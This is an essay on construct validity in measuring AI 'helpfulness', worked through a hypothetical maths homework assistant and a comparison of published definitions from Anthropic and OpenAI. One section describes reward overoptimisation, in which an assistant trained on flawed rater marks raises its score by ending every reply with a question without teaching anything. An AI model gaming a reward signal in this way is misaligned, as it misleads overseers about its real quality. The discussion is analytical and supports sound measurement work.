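# Measuring helpfulness: construct validity when everyday value words become scores

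## How a word like "helpful" becomes a number

Developers of AI systems regularly claim that one model is more helpful, honest or harmless than another. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write replies to what people type. Developers base these claims on numbers such as average ratings, win rates in side-by-side comparisons, and marks against a list of criteria. Helpfulness can't be measured directly, as response time can, so people have to infer it from things they can observe, such as a rater's opinion or a pupil's test result a week later. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct, and they have long experience with constructs like intelligence and anxiety. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct.

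### The homework assistant

In a hypothetical example, a team has two versions of a mathematics homework assistant and must release the one that is more helpful to pupils. Version A writes out the whole solution, while Version B gives one hint at a time and waits for the pupil to try.

A fourteen-year-old types in the equation 3(x + 4) = 21 and her own working, where she expanded the left side to 3x + 4 and got x = 17/3. Version A writes 3x + 12 = 21, then 3x = 9, then x = 3. Version B points out that the 3 multiplies everything inside the bracket and asks her to redo that line.

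If helping the pupil means that she ends up with the right answer, Version A probably does better, since she may give up on Version B halfway. Version A also saves her time and, at nine in the evening, probably leaves her more satisfied. If helping her means that she can solve the next problem alone, Version B is more likely to help, though nobody will know until she tries one. All four are ordinary meanings of "helpful", so the pupil, her father and her teacher could disagree about which version is more helpful and still all be using the word correctly.

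### Four levels between the word and the score

Political scientists had the same problem measuring "democracy" long before anyone rated chatbots. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguished four levels that run from an abstract word down to scores for particular cases. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied the scheme to generative AI with slightly different terms. The levels, from top to bottom, are the background concept, the systematised concept, the instrument and the measurements. Systematisation, operationalisation and application lead down from each level to the next. Interrogation leads back up, because people who examine their scores closely often find a fault at a higher level.

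The background concept includes every meaning the word has before anyone defines it for measurement. For the homework assistant, these meanings are the four senses above and many others, such as being patient or sticking to the method taught in class.

Systematisation narrows all this to one explicit definition, the systematised concept. The team settles on the following: a reply is helpful to the degree that it brings the pupil closer to solving problems of the same kind unaided. Nobody could mark a reply with that sentence alone. A definition also has to connect the concept to things people can observe, through variables that Wallach and colleagues call indicators, together with a rule for combining them. So the team picks three. Correctness, c, is 1 if the mathematics is right and 0 if it is not. Diagnosis, d, runs from 0 to 2 and records how well the reply deals with the pupil's own mistake.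 The remaining step, s, also runs from 0 to 2 and records whether the reply leaves the pupil something to do that she can manage. The helpfulness of a reply is then

h = c × (d + s),

a number from 0 to 4. The multiplication matters. Had the team added the three indicators, a mathematically wrong reply with a good diagnosis and a well-judged next step would have earned 4 points out of 5. With the product it earns nothing.

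All of this happens on paper before the team hires any raters, and Wallach and colleagues see a practical benefit in keeping it there. A teacher or parent can read a definition and object to it, but few could find the same choices in a scoring script. In practice, though, evaluators rarely ask for their views. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), which uses the same framework, notes that there is little research on involving community members in this step.

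Operationalisation turns the definition into an instrument, meaning the guidelines, raters and scoring rule that together produce the numbers. The team writes six pages of guidelines, with examples and counterexamples of a "manageable" step, and tries them out on a small batch. It then chooses raters. Retired mathematics teachers will spot a misdiagnosis, pupils know what confuses other pupils, and anonymous online workers cost least but need the most training. The team hires three teachers and averages their marks.

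The team could also have borrowed an existing instrument, but it would then have adopted that instrument's definition of helpfulness. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) includes a prompt for an LLM judge, a language model that marks other models' responses. The prompt defines helpfulness as "task utility", meaning relevance, completeness, actionability and clarity, and has the judge give a mark from 0 to 4. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses the same range and reserves the top mark for a response "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". Both instruments are sensible for many purposes, but here they would probably favour Version A, since a pupil who pastes in an equation is asking for a solution, and a hint is an incomplete one.

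In the application step, the team draws 200 questions from last term's logs, has both versions answer each one, and gives the replies to the teachers to score. On the bracket problem, Version A gets c = 1, d = 1 (the reply shows her the correct expansion without comment) and s = 0, so h = 1. Version B gets the full 4. Over all 200 questions, Version A averages 1.4 and Version B 2.9. These averages apply to questions like those in the sample, so if last term's logs are nearly all algebra, the averages are not evidence about geometry.

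In the next step, interrogation, one of the teachers reads through the lowest marks and finds a pupil who had solved his equation correctly and only wanted to know whether it was right. Both versions told him it was, and both scored zero because there was no mistake to diagnose and no step left to take. The raters had followed the guidelines, and the guidelines matched the definition, so the fault lay in the definition. The team now has to amend it, and then the guidelines.

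Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often appear to skip the second level, going straight from the background concept to an instrument. Two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a factually true generalisation counts as one. Among mathematics benchmarks, MATH is meant to measure "problem-solving abilities" and FrontierMath a model's potential contributions to research, yet evaluators use both to measure mathematical reasoning.

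Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* that a good definition takes a lot of time and effort to write. A definition that is too loose leaves the scope unclear, and one that is too specific excludes cases that belong and includes others that don't. So it is tempting to let crowdworkers label examples as they see fit and treat a classifier trained on those labels as the definition. The homework team could do much the same by asking thirty people "Which reply is more helpful?" and reporting that 61 per cent chose Version A. That figure would mix several meanings of "helpful" in proportions that depend on who the thirty people are, even though it looks as solid as 1.4 against 2.9.

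### Disputes about the definition and disputes about the instrument

Suppose the team publishes its result and receives two complaints. A father writes that his daughter has homework due in three subjects every morning, and that an assistant that turns a two-minute question into a ten-minute lesson doesn't help her. A teacher who has seen the marked replies writes that the raters give high marks for s to almost any reply that ends in a question, even when the pupil has no hope of answering it.

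The father disputes the definition, so he could accept every mark the raters gave and still reject the conclusion. The teacher may like the definition very much, but she thinks the instrument does not fit it. Better guidelines might satisfy her completely, but neither they nor any amount of rater training would answer the father's objection.

In published arguments, it is harder to tell a dispute about a measure from a dispute about the definition behind it. Adcock and Collier give the example of a researcher who doubts whether Mexico deserved 5 out of 10 on a democracy index for the years before its ruling party lost the presidency in 2000. The researcher may doubt that the index accurately measures democracy as its makers defined it, or may disagree with the definition itself. Until the researcher settles which, no one can tell what evidence would resolve the doubt.

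The team can test its instrument by building a second one for the *same* definition, such as an LLM judge that uses the team's three indicators, and comparing the scores. If the scores differ widely, Wallach and colleagues would suspect the instruments. If the second instrument rests on a different definition, as a pupil satisfaction survey does, a disagreement could come from either the definitions or the instruments, so it is much less informative.

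Researchers also disagree about what "validity" should cover. Adcock and Collier use it only for the fit between the scores and the chosen definition, and treat disputes over the definition as important but separate. Wallach and colleagues apply their validity checks to the definition too. The narrower usage suits a word as contested as "helpful", because under the broader one the same score would be valid for the teacher and invalid for the father on the same evidence. But the narrower usage would also let a team define a helpful reply as a short one, measure length perfectly, and pass. The father's complaint therefore needs an answer whether or not it is called a question of validity.

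### Ways for a score to go wrong

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it under equivalent conditions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100. Scores this inconsistent can't support much of a claim about anything. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable, but it gives everyone the wrong weight. It can still show which of two people is heavier, because the error is the same for both. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) accordingly treats validity as a property of what people conclude from a score, and of what they do with it, rather than of the test. The homework team only wants to know which version is better, so it can tolerate teachers who mark everybody half a point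 too low, but not teachers who are harsh only towards Version A.

Messick names two major threats to construct validity and holds that both are present in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that the instrument misses part of the construct. The team's marks cover single replies, so they miss whether the assistant stays patient over a forty-minute session. Language model benchmarks often have the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of these benchmarks, found that fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the score varies with something outside the construct. Wallach and colleagues cite a finding that results on mathematical reasoning tests correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, which has nothing to do with reasoning. Homework raters might give extra marks for length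 or a cheerful opening line.

Whether something is irrelevant depends on how the construct is defined. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might well be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", a broader construct defined by the American mathematics teachers' council. Similarly, the cheerful opening line contaminates the team's score but would be a legitimate part of a score for pupil satisfaction.

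### From a score to a training signal

So far the team has used its numbers to choose between two finished products, but developers also use such numbers to build them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also known as the *RLHF Book*, describes the standard method. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. They show people pairs of replies, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model can then score any reply, including ones no human has seen. The developers have the assistant write many replies, score them with the reward model, and adjust the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. An LLM judge can replace the reward model. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes judges that mark a reply against a rubric,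 a list of criteria, and combine the marks into a reward. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, feedback from models is cheaper and faster to collect than feedback from people, but it only became reliable enough for this kind of training with models of about GPT-4's ability. Either way, the assistant trains on a proxy. The reward model predicts what raters prefer, which is itself only evidence about whether pupils learn.

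Lambert points out that companies show their users two replies side by side and ask which is better, and that the application determines whether the answers go into training or serve only to compare models. The raw data can be identical in both uses, but how much an error in the score matters depends on the use.

Suppose the teacher is right about question marks, and raters give every reply that ends in a question half a point too much. If Version B ends 60 per cent of its replies that way and Version A only 10 per cent, the error inflates Version B's lead by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.25 points. The lead was 1.5, so Version B still wins, and the score is good enough for describing the two versions. But if the team then trains Version B on the same marks, the assistant can gain another 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points on average by ending every reply with a question, without teaching anyone anything. Training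 favours such gains, and with enough of it the score can keep rising while quality stops improving or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Wallach and colleagues ask evaluators to check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context, and testing a model that has trained on the score is surely a new context.

Choosing between finished versions carries a little of this danger. The danger is small when there are two candidates and the team tuned neither to its raters' habits. If the team generated five hundred versions and released the one with the highest score, that version would very likely ask a lot of questions.

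## Whether the score defines the word or is evidence about it

The homework team's three teachers gave Version B an average of 2.9 points and Version A 1.4. The team can read these invented figures in two ways. It can define "helpful" as scoring well in this procedure, which settles that Version B is more helpful. Or it can treat the figures as evidence about a quality the replies have whether or not anyone marks them, in which case Version B is probably more helpful but the marks could mislead. Anyone who measures something has to choose between these readings early, because the choice determines which later complaints count. The teacher who noticed that raters reward any reply ending in a question has found an error if the marks are evidence, but if they define the word, she has only learned part of what "helpful" means.

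### Length by rod and length by light

The best-known argument for letting the procedure define the word came from the physicist Percy Bridgman. He studied matter at pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before. Every existing gauge failed there, so he had to keep inventing new ones, and he had good reason to wonder what "pressure" meant where no gauge worked. Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, identifies Einstein as another influence. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't, but Einstein showed that the question has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how to judge it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman drew the general conclusion that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a view that became known as operationalism.

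Bridgman's main example is length. To measure a house plot, someone lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark and counts how often this fits. This is impractical over a large stretch of country, so a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points from both ends of it, and calculates the other distances from the angles. The calculation assumes that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds for light beams. For remote stars even the angles become too small to use, and astronomers have to add assumptions about how a star's brightness relates to its spectrum. Bridgman called the rod's length "tactual" and the surveyor's "optical", and thought that strictly they should have separate names. He allowed scientists to keep a single name because nobody had yet detected a difference between the results where both methods work,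 but he regarded the shared name as a convenience that might fail one day.

The view that a measurement defines its word has the advantage of clarity. Newton had written of an absolute time that flows regardless of anything external. Bridgman asked how anyone would measure it, and since nobody could, he called it meaningless rather than false. The view attracted psychologists who wanted to study inner states without endless argument about them. Edward Tolman treated hunger in his rats as the time since their last feeding. Edwin Boring had already written in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test" (Green, 1992, *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*). The homework team would benefit too, because anyone with its guidelines and three similar teachers could repeat the measurement without having to argue about what "helpful" really means.

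### What goes wrong if the definition is taken strictly

Suppose the team has an LLM judge apply the same formula, and its averages come out close to the teachers'. If each procedure defines its own concept, the judge has measured something else and the agreement is a coincidence, though most people would find it reassuring. L. J. Russell raised this objection within a year of Bridgman's book. As Green reports the argument, on a strict reading, a ruler and a surveyor's triangulation giving the same length means no more than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler across his chest both reading 37. The same would hold for two rulers, or for one ruler on two different days. The philosopher Carl Hempel complained that concepts of length and temperature would multiply without end, whereas science tries to explain a great deal with a few concepts. Bridgman held that researchers should show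 that two procedures measure one thing before assuming it. That demand is fair, but it presupposes that there could be one thing for both to measure.

If a method defines the concept it measures, the philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out, the method is automatically valid and there is no sense in checking it. Yet people do find errors in measures, sometimes without having a better one. In the eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to know how hot his kilns were, at temperatures where mercury boils away and glass melts. Clay shrinks in great heat, so he based a scale on the shrinkage. When he later converted it to Fahrenheit, the reading for his air furnace was 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell did not believe such figures. Anyone who used silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, but Wedgwood's scale put its melting point four and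 a half times higher than red heat. This argument did not depend on a rival thermometer, only on what people who work with fires and metals already know about heat. A strict operationalist would have to reject it and say that Wedgwood's scale correctly measured a separate concept, clay-temperature.

The homework team has already behaved like Daniell. It saw that zero was the wrong score for confirming a pupil's correct answer and decided to amend its definition. If "helpful" meant only what the formula measured, the team would have had no error to correct.

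The strict view also gives no basis for applying a result to new cases. Bridgman held that concepts are undefined in regions no experiment has reached, and that anyone who talks about those regions is extrapolating loosely and should know it. On this view, the team can report only that three teachers gave certain marks to replies to 200 questions from last term. But the team wants to know how the assistant will serve next year's pupils, which is also the main concern of a school deciding whether to buy it. Bridgman's caution is healthy, but to make a forecast, the team needs some idea of something that the marks reflect and that would also be present in the new cases.

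### Operational definitions as working tools

Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his famous sentence was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". The philosopher Uljana Feest offers a similar defense of the psychologists who followed him. In her account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, they were "partially and temporarily specifying" their usage by stating which observable signs they would take to indicate the thing they were studying. Tolman used hours without food to control how hungry his rats were during an experiment, but he never denied that hunger is a feeling. Chang defends operations for a different purpose. When researchers extend a word to new domains, well-specified procedures give them fixed points at which to check that it still means what it did.

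This milder position suits a team with a deadline. For this release, the team can count a reply as helpful to the degree that it scores well on the formula, start work right away, and replace the formula later. But the reason for replacing it has to come from outside the formula, such as a finding that pupils who received high-scoring replies did no better afterwards. A team that would revise its definition on such grounds already regards the score as evidence about something else, even if it still calls the score a definition.

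### Constructs and the network around them

Psychologists worked out the evidence view in the 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association had to specify what test publishers should check before releasing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained the committee's new term, construct validity. Testers need construct validity whenever no single outcome or set of tasks is accepted as an adequate definition of the quality being measured.

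They illustrate this with an imaginary test X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means that two quantities are unrelated, and 1 that they rise and fall together exactly.) If the tester claims only that X predicts sweating, this correlation is enough evidence. If the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, more evidence is needed, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat over exams. X also correlates 0.45 with how tense a student's friends say he is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety disorders score highest on it and psychopathic personalities lowest. X is almost unrelated to social class, career aims and values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

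Together these expectations make up what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, a system of laws (often only rough statistical ones) that connect the construct to things people can observe and to other constructs. The word "anxiety" gets its scientific meaning from its place in the network, and at least some of the connections must lead to observations. When a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be wrong. Researchers have some freedom in deciding which to change, but if their predictions keep failing, they can't go on claiming that the test measures the construct.

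For the homework marks, the network might start with a few everyday expectations. Pupils who receive high-scoring replies should more often solve the next similar problem on their own. Replies by experienced tutors should score higher than a printed answer key. Adding a compliment to a reply should not change its mark. None of these expectations defines helpfulness, and the team could drop any one of them and keep the concept.

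A network can also overturn the evidence it started from. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust the mercury thermometer partly because its readings roughly matched what they felt. But the thermometer was more consistent than touch, and it gave the same melting points each time. Today, when the two differ, people believe the thermometer. Cronbach and Meehl call this the "bootstraps" effect and also find it in intelligence testing, where teachers' opinions of their pupils first served as evidence for the Binet scale, but people later trusted the scale over those opinions. The same could happen with raters' opinions of replies. They are a reasonable place to begin, and a good record of what pupils learned could later show where the raters are wrong.

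*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives a procedure for part of this. A measure should agree with independent measures of the same thing (convergence) and differ from measures of other things (discrimination). The procedure requires measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, because measures can agree simply by sharing a method. If the same teachers rate replies for helpfulness and politeness on the same form, the two sets of ratings may agree mostly because a teacher who likes a reply gives it high marks for everything. That tendency doesn't affect a pupil's performance on the next problem.

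Both kinds of evidence can put rough limits on how much of a score is due to the construct. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition is no part of creativity. So at least 0.40² = 16 per cent of the test's reliable variation is unrelated to creativity. The test also correlates 0.60 with performance on laboratory puzzles that require some creativity, which suggests that at least 0.60² = 36 per cent is due to creativity. The share due to creativity would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent. Cronbach and Meehl call the lower limit tentative because the test and the puzzles might also share something irrelevant. Even so, a range like this is more informative than calling the test "valid".

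### Does validity include consequences?

Messick merged the separate kinds of validity into a single judgment about whether the interpretation and use of scores are justified, and all evidence, from statistics to the effects of using a test, bears on that judgment. He argued that consequences belong in it because choosing to measure something in a certain way expresses values, and using the scores then affects how people understand the thing measured. In his view, harm counts against validity mainly when it comes from a fault in the measurement. If the teachers' marks ignore whether the wording is too hard for weaker readers, and those pupils end up with an assistant they can't follow, the harm exposes such a fault. If the father's daughter gets to bed late because Version B makes her work things out, the marks are not at fault.

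Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, define validity much more narrowly. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations can be evidence of this causal link, but they aren't enough to make a test valid. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but measuring children's feet doesn't test their reading. On this view, social consequences matter a great deal to whether people should use a test, but not to whether it is valid.

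Their condition is hard to apply to helpfulness. The everyday word covers several qualities that can vary separately, so there may be no single attribute that causes the marks. The team's narrower definition is more promising. But a teacher marks a reply before any pupil has learned from it, so the learning can't cause the mark. Some property of the reply, such as a hint that fits the pupil's mistake, could cause both. The condition is useful because it shows that the team has to find out what in a reply raises a teacher's mark, and whether the same thing makes pupils better at algebra. A high correlation on last term's questions would not settle that, because well-fitted hints and closing questions may have tended to occur together, and one could have raised the marks while the other produced the learning.

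The two accounts are about different questions, and a team that has to release something needs to answer both. Keeping the accounts separate is clearer, though, because otherwise people can mistake an objection to how the school uses the marks for proof that the teachers marked badly.

### Seven ways of looking at a score

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, combined the older traditions for computer scientists into seven aspects of construct validity. Like Messick, they include consequences, and they treat validity as a matter of degree. The seven aspects apply to the homework marks as follows.

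| Aspect | What to check | In the homework example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The scores look plausible | A reply consisting of "Well done!" should not come top |
| Content | The score covers the construct and nothing else | The formula has no term for whether a fourteen-year-old can follow the wording |
| Convergent | The score agrees with trusted measures of the same construct | Tutors who watch pupils at work should favour the same replies |
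| Discriminant | The score does not track other constructs | A compliment added to a reply should not raise its mark |
| Predictive | The score predicts related things that are not part of it | Pupils given high-scoring replies should do better on the next day's quiz |
| Hypothesis | The score bears out substantial beliefs about the construct | If practice with feedback beats copying, pupils who copy should get less help by this measure |
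| Consequential | Using the score has acceptable effects | A school that buys on these marks should not leave pupils with little free time worse off |

Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the predictive and hypothesis aspects overlap, and that some traditions merge them. They also warn about convergence. Scores that predict reoffending from arrest records will agree with other scores built on arrest records, and all of them will miss crimes that led to no arrest. Similarly, an LLM judge trained on the three teachers' marks would give similar marks and reproduce the teachers' preference for question marks.

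In one of their cases, several of these checks reveal the same fault. American health systems used software to pick out patients who would benefit most from extra care. Need is hard to measure, so the software predicted each patient's future costs instead. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18 per cent of the patients selected by one such model were Black, fewer than the country's health disparities would suggest, and that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. Black patients with the same needs had cost less in the past because they had less access to care. The software may have predicted costs very well, but its designers had used cost as a proxy for need, so accurate predictions looked like success as long as nobody distinguished the two.

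### Statistics in place of a theory

In practice, researchers can run all the checks on a score without working out what the word means. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) criticize well-being research for this in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* They accept the reasoning behind construct validation, that a measure is trustworthy if it fits everything else people know about the subject. But they object that researchers consult the statistics and leave out the theory.

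The Satisfaction with Life Scale has five items, and its developers found that one underlying factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Scores from 53 elderly people in Illinois also correlated 0.43 with ratings from a long interview, which the field considers adequate. But almost everything correlates with well-being to some degree, so many patterns look plausible. Questions about how people judge their lives track income more closely, while questions about how they feel track things like being treated with respect and having friends to count on. Either kind could pass the usual tests. Some researchers have preferred the first kind because it responds more to income and government, but someone who thinks that well-being consists mainly in good feelings and good company would take the same figures as a reason to prefer the second.

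The PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire, shows how a careful procedure can produce a poor list of items. Its developers started with a long list of English mood words and cut it down statistically until further words added little. The final list includes "alert" and "attentive" but leaves out joy, sadness and tranquillity. Someone could build a helpfulness rubric the same way, by collecting the words raters use about replies ("clear", "friendly", "thorough", "well organised") and keeping those whose ratings rise and fall together. The rubric would be consistent and easy to use, but it might include nothing about whether the pupil learned anything.

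Alexandrova and Haybron propose an extra condition, normative validity, which requires a measure to reflect what is important about the thing it measures. They think papers that validate a measure should discuss this at least briefly, though they admit that philosophers disagree about what matters for well-being. Psychologists don't always do even the statistical part of validation as Cronbach and Meehl intended. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers test a network of expectations at all, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

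It is unclear how far data may correct a theory of well-being. In *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, Lange and Grünbaum (2023) consider someone who doubts that science can measure well-being at all. They argue that construct validation can answer her only if the theory of well-being can be revised when the correlations don't match its predictions. Many moral philosophers reject such revision because they think argument and thought experiments settle what makes a life go well, whatever surveys show. Letting data revise the theory seems to leave out the evaluative side of the concept, but if data can't revise it, successful validation gives the doubter no reason to change her mind.

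Alexandrova has suggested a compromise elsewhere, in which such data can test theories about what is good for particular groups, such as children or cancer patients, but not general theories of the good life. Lange and Grünbaum reply that someone who trusts philosophical argument about lives in general will trust it about children's lives too, so the compromise assumes what that person denies.

"Helpful" both describes and commends, so the homework team faces a small version of the same problem. Suppose its marks fail to predict who solves the next problem but do predict which pupils come back to the app the following evening. A product manager might conclude that helpfulness was about returning all along, while the teachers would conclude that the marks are bad. The team can handle this without a general theory of value. It can use the data to judge whether hints are a good sign of learning,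 and leave pupils, parents and teachers to argue over whether the assistant's purpose is learning. The doubter could still reject the definition they settle on, but she would know what she was rejecting, and the team would not have changed the meaning of its score after seeing the results.

### "Helpful is whatever raters prefer"

A developer who shows people pairs of replies and reports the win rate as "helpfulness" has adopted an operational definition of the word, usually without saying so. The definition has advantages. Nobody has to write long guidelines, and raters can respond to qualities that a guideline writer would not have thought of. The same method works for poems and tax questions, and it lets the people who use a product decide what is good about it.

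A developer who defines *helpful* as preferred can no longer ask whether the raters preferred the wrong reply, or whether they liked it for its length. If thirty parents prefer Version A and thirty teachers prefer Version B, the two groups haven't disagreed, since each has defined its own word. Cronbach and Meehl warned against the same confusion in psychological testing. They imagine someone checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings, and remark that the trait is not really meant to be "social stimulus value to psychiatrists". One psychiatrist finds a patient easy-going but rates him rigid because he straightened a desk blotter. The rating and the test score are each a piece of evidence about the patient, just as a rater's choice is a piece of evidence about a reply.

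Letting the score define "helpful" does the most harm when a model trains on the preferences behind the score. Cronbach and Meehl borrow a distinction about coaching from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and her schoolwork also improves, the test still measures intellectual functioning. If only the score rises, the test is a poor measure of it. A developer can likewise ask whether a model whose win rate rose in training also became more helpful, but only if "helpful" means something besides winning.

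A team can still reasonably let preference settle the matter in some cases. One is when people's liking is what counts, as with the assistant's greeting or the colour of its buttons. Another is when the raters will use the reply themselves and can see its whole value on the spot. Somebody who wants a title for her own short story, for example, can judge well which of two suggestions helped more. The choice should also be between a few finished versions that nobody has tuned to please these raters.

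The homework assistant meets hardly any of these conditions, because the benefit shows up days later and the person choosing between two replies is often not the pupil. The team can still publish its preference figures if it follows Bridgman's advice and gives them their own name. The invented poll would support the claim that "the thirty adults we asked chose Version A in 61 per cent of their comparisons". To say which version helps pupils more, the team would also have to write down what it means by helping them.

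## Writing the definition: what is kept and what is left out

Any definition precise enough to mark replies against will leave out part of what people mean by "helpful". Six facets matter for the homework assistant: accuracy, effort saved, the pupil's long-term interest, her autonomy in choosing the kind of help she gets, her comfort, and effects on third parties, such as the teacher who reads her homework to find out what the class has understood. These facets often conflict, so a definition that keeps all six can't settle the hard cases until somebody ranks them. The homework team's definition keeps only accuracy and one part of long-term interest, the pupil's progress towards solving problems unaided. AI developers have published choices of this kind since 2021, and their choices differ widely.

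### Published definitions of helpfulness

The slogan "helpful, honest and harmless" comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Under "helpful", they ask the assistant to make a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as concisely and efficiently as possible, provided that this does no harm. It should also ask for details it needs, respond with some sensitivity, and ideally redirect ill-informed requests, such as one for help building a website in assembly language. This definition centers on saving effort and mentions comfort, but leaves accuracy to "honest" and most harm to others to "harmless". A score for helpfulness alone therefore does not show whether the answers are true. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues point out in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025) that the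 original paper warned that the criteria are partly subjective and that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how they define them.

A year later Yuntao Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained an assistant on human preferences in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The researchers wanted to test a training method, and for the most part they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", so each worker decided which facets of helpfulness counted. This was defensible for their purpose, because testing whether training can raise a preference signal doesn't require knowing what the signal means. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues suspect that it set a bad example, because many later papers reported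 gains in helpfulness without defining the word.

Other fields did define helpfulness, but in ways that have little in common. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *We Need an Adaptive Interpretation of Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Principles*, collected seven definitions. In research on explanations, helpfulness is a measurable improvement in how well users perform a task. In work on robots that cooperate with people, it is the reduction in human effort. A study of feedback between students measured it by features of the text, including praise and examples, and a study of AI suggestions for designers included unexpectedness in its measure. Huang and colleagues conclude that the meaning should adapt to the context. This is sensible, but it means that helpfulness scores from different contexts are not comparable.

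The two best-known current texts are much broader. One is the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, also written mainly by Askell. Anthropic distinguishes helpfulness from naive instruction-following and from pleasing the user. It asks Claude to attend to what the person wants right now, the deeper goal behind the request, the unstated standards a good answer should meet, the person's right to decide matters within their own life, and their wellbeing, including in the long run. Anthropic considers relying on Claude fine if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write it, but that changes if they have said they want to improve their skills. The fourteen-year-old hasn't said so, but she did type in her own working, which a good tutor would take as a hint that she wants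 to learn.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI restructured its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models that take more consequential actions must understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Care includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected.

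The examples in the new Spec show how OpenAI wants models to handle conflicts between facets. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse and who then wants a chocolate cake. The model should ask him once, out of concern for his long-term interest, and place the order if he confirms, out of respect for his autonomy. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, the model shouldn't ask. The new Spec has mostly dropped comfort. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance on the grounds that manner should follow each user's preferences.

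Under human agency, OpenAI wants models to strengthen people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". When a pupil demands the full solution, Version B better supports her understanding, while Version A better supports her choice. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, contained almost this case. A company had told its mathematics tutor to give hints, and a pupil told it to ignore that and solve the problem. OpenAI's preferred reply kept to hints because the company's instructions outrank the pupil's. That ruling settles who decides, but not which reply helps her more. OpenAI defends this approach on principle in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, arguing that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

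Against the six facets, the definitions compare as follows.

| Definition of "helpful" | Accuracy | Effort saved | Long-term interest | Autonomy | Comfort | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Under "honest" | Yes | No | No | Briefly | Under "harmless" |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Up to each worker | Up to each worker | Up to each worker | Up to each worker | Up to each worker | Mostly under "harmless" |
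| Robot cooperation | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's constitution, 2026 | Under honesty | Yes | Yes | Yes | As part of wellbeing | Under ethics |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2026 (all five values) | Under honesty | Yes | Yes, usually by asking | Yes | Mostly left to the user | Under harm and care |
| Homework team | Yes | No | Only the next problems | No | No | No |

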